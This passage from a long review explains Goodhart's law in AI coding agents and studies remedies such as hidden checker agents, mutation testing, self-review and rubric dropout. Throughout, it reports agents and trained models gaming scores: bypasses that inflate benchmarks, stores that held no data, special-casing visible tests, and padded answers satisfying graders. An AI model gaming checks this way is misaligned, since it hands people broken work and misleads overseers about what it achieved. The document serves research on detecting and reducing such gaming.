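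Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the loss. If the robot can hold constant the attributes its objective leaves out, and the objective matches the person's preferences over the rest, every gain in the objective also benefits the person. Alternatively, the person can choose the attributes that currently matter most, let the robot improve them for a short time, and then choose again. The second way works only if the robot does not waste resources and does not change the world faster than the person can respond.

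### Benign, weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

A different approach treats the score as the true goal plus an error, and asks what a very high score implies about the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish three ways in which the measure can fail:

- **Benign:** among very high scores, the correlation between score and goal disappears, but the goal still rises towards its maximum.
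- **Weak:** the expected goal stays below some limit short of its maximum, however high the score.
- **Strong:** the expected goal falls towards its minimum as the score rises.

Suppose the goal and the error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of 4 then implies an expected goal of 2, because the goal and the error contribute equally on average. This form is benign because choosing the highest score is still the right policy, even though the score exaggerates the quality by a factor of two.

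The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. The table compares normally distributed error with error from the Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed example.

| Score | Expected goal with a normal error | Expected goal with a Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With the Cauchy error, a score of 100 almost certainly comes from an enormous error, so it gives almost no information about the goal. In this weak form, the gain from choosing high scores disappears, and the expected value of the goal returns to its average of zero.

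The strong form can occur when the error tends to be larger where the goal's value is low. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of this, the goal has a minimum of 0 and an average of 1. With one choice of settings, their formula implies that keeping only cases with scores above 20 reduces that average to about 0.0025.

Majka and El-Mhamdi find that a normally distributed goal and error remain benign even when they are correlated, but they assume that the goal varies more than the error. Without that assumption, normal distributions do not guarantee a benign result. If the error has four times the variance of the goal and their correlation is −0.75, a score of 4 implies an expected goal of −1, which is worse than average. Narrowing could well create such a negative correlation, since the effort that inflates the score is taken from the rest of the work.

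The key-value stores look like a case of the strong form. The finished stores beat the best existing ones by up to 4.6 times, while the tricks produced apparent gains of 6 and 37 times. These gains have different baselines, but the largest came from stores that held no data. When a bypass can raise the score more than honest work can, an extreme score is a reason to inspect the code.

A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so the relevant measure is the share of perfect scores that come from a bypass. If 10% of attempts pass every test honestly and 5% do so through a bypass, a third of the perfect scores are misleading. That share rises when the work gets harder and fewer attempts pass honestly, even if the bypass becomes no more common.

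Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation. They add that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation starts to do harm, and conclude that optimisation must be limited. Their claim about the default goes further than Majka and El-Mhamdi's results, in which the strong form depends on a specially constructed relation between goal and error. The breaking point is hard to locate in software too. A sixfold speedup prompted a reviewer to read the code, but the 17% gain from using keys as list positions was small enough to pass for an ordinary improvement.

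## Which changes to the scoring bring back the neglected work?

The most direct remedy is to test whatever the agent neglects. Some of these tests take little effort. For example, installing the software on a clean machine reveals a missing manifest, and agents repair nearly all such faults once they see the error message. Untested behaviour is harder to cover because features combine in far more ways than a suite can check. Readability is harder still because it has no simple test.

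### More visible tests

Zhao and colleagues tried this remedy on several SpecBench tasks by giving the agents three versions of the visible suite. The first had the usual tests of single features. The second added tests that combine features, and the third added combinations about as hard as those in the held-out suite. The held-out tests were the same in all three cases.

When the visible tests included combinations, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. Extra tests therefore seem to help mainly when the agent can already do the work.

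The database result is encouraging, but the task has only 11 held-out tests, so the drop amounts to about three of them. Runs on this task also vary a lot, since the database with isolated handlers had a gap of 65 points.

The gap can also shrink without the software improving. Suppose a database passes all 15 visible tests and 7 of the 11 held-out ones, a gap of 36 points. If the researchers add 15 combined queries to the visible suite and the same code passes 9 of them, its visible score falls to 80% and the gap to 16 points. SpecBench agents usually passed nearly all their visible tests, so this probably explains only part of the drop, but the held-out score would have been a clearer measure.

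Zhao and colleagues think the compiler's gap grew because its parts depend so closely on one another that the new tests imposed conflicting requirements. That is plausible, but gaps on this task ranged from zero to 99 points, so a few unusual runs could also explain the change.

More tests of the same kind can still miss a problem. The agents that rebuilt the table component did not use their libraries, which only the audit and ablation revealed. They could have passed any number of extra browser tests without fixing this.

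### Security tests as part of the request

Tests of a different kind can help more. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, gave models 31 small Python tasks with a security risk, such as checking web addresses. Each task had visible and hidden tests, and both sets covered ordinary function as well as security. The hidden tests used different kinds of attack from the visible ones, so a program that handled only the visible attacks could not pass.

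The researchers compared four procedures. In two of them, the model wrote the program in one go, either from the written requirement alone or with the visible tests as well. In the other two, it started from the requirement alone and could revise its program up to twice after a visible test failed, using either the full error logs or a short summary that put security failures first. The table covers 465 attempts for each procedure.

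| Procedure | Passed all visible tests | Of these, failed a hidden test | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement alone | 213 | 12 (5.6%) | 201 |
| Visible tests shown at the start | 389 | 73 (18.8%) | 316 |
| Revision after full error logs | 360 | 49 (13.6%) | 311 |
| Revision after short summaries | 360 | 50 (13.9%) | 310 |

Showing the tests made a perfect visible score less reliable, as expected, since programs could then be written to fit them. It also produced over a hundred more programs that passed every test. A team judging only by the failure rate among passing programs would choose the first procedure and end up with the fewest good programs.

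Showing the model the tests raised the share of programs that passed the hidden tests by an average of 19.3 percentage points across nine combinations of model and benchmark, but lowered it in two of them. In one of those two, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote working programs more often, but the share of its programs that were secure fell from 75% to 56%.

The revision results are easier to interpret because the model started from the same program each time. Given full logs, it got 83 failing programs to pass the hidden tests and broke three good ones. Given summaries, it fixed 80 and broke none. The two kinds of feedback led to the same outcome in 453 of 465 cases, so the form of the feedback hardly mattered.

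More rounds of revision do not help when no visible test fails, because the model receives no feedback. On one benchmark, every program that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote with the tests in view passed them, yet 18% of those programs failed the hidden tests.

With only 31 tasks, none of the differences between procedures was statistically significant after Liang and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The programs were also much smaller than those in SpecBench. Still, the study usefully complements the training experiment in which resistance to SQL attacks collapsed. Test suites should probably include any security requirement that can be written as a test.

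### A checker that keeps its tests

Another option is to hide the strongest tests from the agent that builds the software. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) found that hiding every test almost eliminated cheating but made agents worse at ordinary tasks. Sion and April propose a compromise in which a second agent, the checker, writes its own tests and tells the builder only about failures.

They tried this on three small Python services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. Each has a specification of ten requirements. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. A checker using the same model then started in a new conversation that contained none of the builder's reasoning or tests. It wrote tests from the specification alone, then read the program and added more.

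Sion and April compared the two sets of tests on 46 planted faults. Each fault was a small edit to a correct version of a service. The visible tests missed all of these edits, but a hidden suite caught them. Two other language models wrote the booking and loan services and their faults, which made it harder for the researchers to favour their own method. The table shows the share of faults that each set of tests detected.

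| Author of the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Checker, same model | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Checker, GPT-5.5 | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The checker using the builder's own model did better on 11 faults, worse on one, and the same on the other 34. Chance is unlikely to explain this, but the two checkers differed on so few faults that the size of the advantage is uncertain.

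Payments are a good example of what the builder's tests missed. If a customer's connection fails, the app may send the same payment request again, and a key attached to the request keeps the service from charging twice. The specification ties that key to the user. The builder programmed this correctly every time but never tested it. When a planted fault tied the key to the login session instead, the key stopped working after the user logged in again, but all the builder's tests still passed. The checker sometimes caught this fault and a similar one.

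All 15 of the builder's programs passed every visible and hidden test, so severe narrowing is not universal, at least when a strong model builds a small program from a precise specification. For the same reason, the study cannot show whether a checker turns a bad program into a good one. The checker's contribution was peripheral. It added tests that would protect the service when someone changed it later.

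The checker from another provider brought no improvement over the builder's own tests, although a different model might be less likely to share the builder's blind spots. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so they cannot separate the effect of a different provider from the effect of a less able checker. GPT-5.5 also processed less text, about 70,000 tokens (pieces of words) per run against 126,000, so it may have done less work.

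### Why the builder receives only counterexamples

When one of the checker's tests fails, the builder receives a counterexample consisting of the input that caused the failure, what the program did, and the requirement it broke. The builder does not see the test's code or a suggested repair. Sion and April argue that the checker's suite would otherwise become another visible suite for the builder to fit.

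For the sorting program that stops after three comparisons, the checker might report that it turned [4, 3, 2, 1] into [2, 3, 4, 1], although the output must run from smallest to largest. An honest builder would look for the flaw in the method. A builder concerned only with the score could add a special case for that list, but the checker would then rerun its whole suite, and the program would still sort [6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1] incorrectly.

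The protection is limited because every counterexample reveals one hidden input. After enough rounds, the builder could have a special case for every test in the suite. Sion and April allow three rounds, which limits how many inputs are revealed but also how many chances the builder has to fix a real fault. Their experiment could not show how well this works, because the builder had no faulty programs to repair.

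Checkers can also be wrong. Between 0.7% and 2.3% of their tests rejected correct behaviour, mostly where the specification left a point open. If a release rule requires every test to pass, even these rare mistakes will often delay correct programs. With a suite of 100 tests, each with a 0.7% chance of being wrong, about half of all correct programs would fail at least one. In the study, the same-model checker's tests would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs. Six of those blocks came from a defect in the researchers' software, which could not run one common form of test. With the defect repaired, the tests would still have blocked eight programs.

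None of the false alarms damaged a program, because the builder could reject a counterexample that contradicted the specification. In one case, the builder correctly diagnosed the defect in the researchers' software. A person must still settle such disputes, so the method shifts some human work from reading code to judging disagreements about it. The method can also improve the request. In 91% of runs, the checker found at least one question that the specification left open, such as whether an empty payment key was valid.

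### How good are tests that agents write?

All of this depends on the checker writing good tests, and most agents are not very good at it. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured this in TestSuiteBench with the mutation score. A mutant is a copy of a correct program with one deliberate fault, and a test "kills" it by failing on it. The score is

mutants killed ÷ all mutants,

and tests that fail on the correct program do not count towards it.

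Suppose we run the five sorting tests on four mutants. The first mutant drops repeated numbers, so the test with [2, 2, 1] kills it. The second ignores minus signs when comparing numbers, so the test with [9, −4, 0] kills it. The third stops after three comparisons, and the fourth crashes on lists of more than a hundred numbers. The last two survive all five tests, so the mutation score is 50%.

TestSuiteBench has 165 applications, with an average of 74 mutants each. The table compares each model's tests with the programs it wrote from the same specifications.

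| Model | Mutation score | Reference tests passed by its own programs | Cost per test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

Combining test suites from several models did not help much. Together, the suites from Opus, Sol and Gemini killed 59% of all the mutants, compared with 54% for Opus alone. Increasing the amount of reasoning helped somewhat more, raising Sol's score from 31% at its lowest setting to 47% at its highest, for about five times the cost.

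Egashira and colleagues chose faults that were hard to notice, so the scores are a harsh measure of everyday testing. Of the mutants, 73% fail only one test in a reference suite that typically has hundreds, while an ordinary bug often breaks many tests at once. This may partly explain why the builder's own tests in Sion and April's study caught 85% of the planted faults, though those services were also much smaller.

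The kind of fault agents' tests miss matters more here than the exact score. According to Egashira and colleagues, agents tend to test the main functions and leave out combinations of inputs and unusual cases. In one application, a search command had to accept several files, and a mutant ignored every file after the first. Sol tested the command with a single file and missed the fault. SpecBench agents neglected similar combinations when they built software. An agent that writes extra tests for its own work is therefore likely to omit the tests it most needs.

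Making an agent pass its own tests is also risky, because about 12% of the generated tests failed on the correct program. An agent that treated all of its tests as requirements would sometimes break correct code to satisfy them.

### Asking the agent to review itself

An easier option is to ask the agent whether it is exploiting the scoring, without changing the scoring itself. Zhao and colleagues tried this in their earlier study of agents that improve existing code. The model reviewed its past attempts, including the code changes and visible scores, and judged whether it was making real improvements. If the review flagged possible exploitation, later prompts included that warning.

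Reviews took place at random after 10%, 15% or 20% of steps, or whenever the agent set a new best score. The table shows how often the visible score rose without a real improvement.

| When the model reviewed its work | GPU kernels | Optimisation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
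| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

On the kernels, two settings cut the rate to about 60% and the other two had no effect. There is no obvious reason why 15 reviews in a run of 100 steps would help when 10 or 20 would not, so that result may be partly luck. Reviewing each new best score makes more sense, because that is when an exploit would first raise the score. But this setting had the lowest rate on the kernels and the highest on the optimisation problems. There were only ten optimisation problems, so the increase is uncertain too.

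Even if these rates really fell, the software might not be better. An agent that became too cautious to change anything would have a rate of zero, because its visible score would never improve. The reviewing model also had no new information, only the same visible scores as before, and it could not tell from those that a faster kernel makes no difference to a whole training job.

Self-review may work better with today's models, which are much stronger than the ones in this study, but the results so far give little reason to rely on it. There is also little reason to rely on telling an agent not to treat the tests as the goal, which seemed to help at most one of the two agents in the table experiment.

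### Weaker incentives

Economists have also considered making the score matter less. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it. If nobody can measure the task, only the second option is possible. They therefore argue for fixed wages, and for weak bonuses even where some results are easy to measure.

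The argument depends on people doing some work without a bonus, like the contractor in the example, who was content with a fixed wage. Someone who did only what the bonus rewarded would do nothing for a fixed wage.

Coding agents seem to meet this condition. In the table experiment, Claude wrote package manifests and its own tests when it had no suite to run, but the finished libraries lacked at least 33 of the 222 tested behaviours. In everyday use, one way to weaken the incentive might be to give the agent the tests without telling it to continue until they all pass. Nobody seems to have systematically varied the strength of that instruction while measuring both the score and the neglected work.

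With GRPO, the training method described earlier, a smaller reward for passing does not weaken the incentive to pass. The method divides by the spread of the rewards, so if two of eight programs pass, each has an advantage of about 1.7 whether a pass earns 1 point or 0.1. To weaken the incentive, developers would have to mix in rewards for other qualities or stop the training sooner.

### Separate jobs

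Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a way to keep strong incentives. In their model, an employer who can divide many small tasks between two workers does best to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to the other. The employer then gives the first worker a strong incentive and the second a weak one. In a factory, one person might earn a piece rate for output while another maintains the machines for a fixed wage.

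The equivalent for software would be one agent that works on the failing tests and another, unscored, that looks after packaging, documentation and structure. Carlini gave some of the agents on Claude's C Compiler such jobs, but there was no version of the compiler built without those agents for comparison.

Some neglected work is much easier to hand to a second agent than the rest. A second agent can write a manifest once the program is finished, but it cannot add a safe way of building database queries or a clear structure without rewriting code that already passes the tests, and each rewrite may break something. Sion and April's checker avoids this risk because it never edits the program. They also insist that its reward must not depend on the builder's success, since a checker rewarded for passing results would have the same reason as the builder to overlook faults.

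### Keeping the scoring rule opaque

Students who do not know the exam questions have to study the whole syllabus. Jeremy Bentham made this argument about civil service examinations in 1830. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, asked when it holds for incentive pay.

In Ederer and colleagues' model, a worker has two tasks and knows which one is easier, but the employer, who wants both done, does not. Some workers find the first task easier and others the second. If pay rises in proportion to results at rates known in advance, no choice of contracts gets both kinds of worker to work on both tasks. The employer can solve this by tossing a coin to decide which task will pay more, and telling the worker only that the toss will happen.

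Suppose the winning task pays 1 per unit and the other pays nothing. A worker has 10 hours, and a unit takes 1 hour on the easier task and 1¼ hours on the harder one. Spending every hour on the easier task earns either 10 or nothing, for an average of 5. Producing equal amounts of both earns about 4.4 for certain. A worker who dislikes risk may well prefer the 4.4, in which case the employer gets both tasks done.

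A worker who dislikes risk will want higher pay to accept the uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues prove that a known rule is better if the worker has no private knowledge about the tasks, if the worker hardly minds risk, or if the employer does not need both tasks badly enough.

Two of these conditions probably hold for a coding agent. It often learns which shortcuts are easy before anyone else does, and a customer may need every part of the job, as with a library that is useless without its installation files. But ordinary training favours whatever earns the highest average reward, so the agent has no aversion to risk that would make it balance its effort. In the example, it would choose the 10-or-nothing option.

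Unpredictable tests could still help in another way, by letting more checks affect the reward. Suppose a company has 1,000 checks but can run only 15 for each training task. If it always runs the same 15, the other 985 have no effect on the reward. If it draws 15 at random each time, every check counts equally on average, so even an agent that does not mind risk has a reason to satisfy them all. A table of saved answers would also have to cover all 1,000. But the benefit comes from the breadth of the pool, so a quality that none of the 1,000 checks measures would remain neglected.

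Hidden checks also need to have consequences. In SpecBench, agents read in the specifications that people would use the features in combination, and the held-out tests checked those combinations. But the results never affected which version the search kept, and large gaps remained.

### Dropping criteria at random

The closest thing to a trial of unpredictable scoring comes from training models to answer medical and scientific questions. A language model often grades such answers against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the main side effects" or "well organised". In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same question were graded on the same criteria, so they could still be compared fairly.

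A cheap model graded the answers during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger model not used in training graded answers to a separate set of questions. The table gives the stronger model's scores for Qwen3-8B, first at their highest point and then averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | Medical: best | Medical: late | Science: best | Science: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
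| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Without dropout, the stronger model's scores peaked and then fell, while the cheap model's scores kept rising. By the end, many answers consisted of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied general criteria about organisation but contained little information. Dropout slowed this decline. On the science questions, it helped most with criteria that required real content, such as comparing findings or explaining limitations, so it brought back some neglected work. On the medical questions, leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none, perhaps because too few remained to represent a good answer.

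Yang and colleagues suggest an explanation that does not depend on a dislike of risk. Suppose one answer is 4 points ahead of its rivals on a single criterion, and another is 1 point ahead on each of four criteria. If training leaves out each criterion half the time, both are 2 points ahead on average. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, while the second's is between 1 and 3 about 88% of the time. A model learns more slowly from an erratic signal, so training should favour answers that are good in several ways. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established cause.

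Stopping early would have worked better than dropout alone. On the science questions, ordinary training scored 67.5% at its best point, about 10 points more than the dropout runs averaged late in training. But finding that point requires a trustworthy second grader, and the one in this study cost about 20 times as much as the grader used for training, while dropout adds no cost. The evidence for dropout is still limited to apparently one run per condition and models of at most 8 billion parameters.

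It is also unclear whether the method would work for code. Criteria in a rubric often overlap, so the rest can still separate good answers from bad ones when some are left out. But only one test may expose a particular fault, and leaving it out would sometimes give a broken program the full reward. The experiment with weak and strong tests suggests that models trained on such rewards become worse at repairing software. It seems safer to start by dropping criteria for style or structure while keeping every test of correctness.
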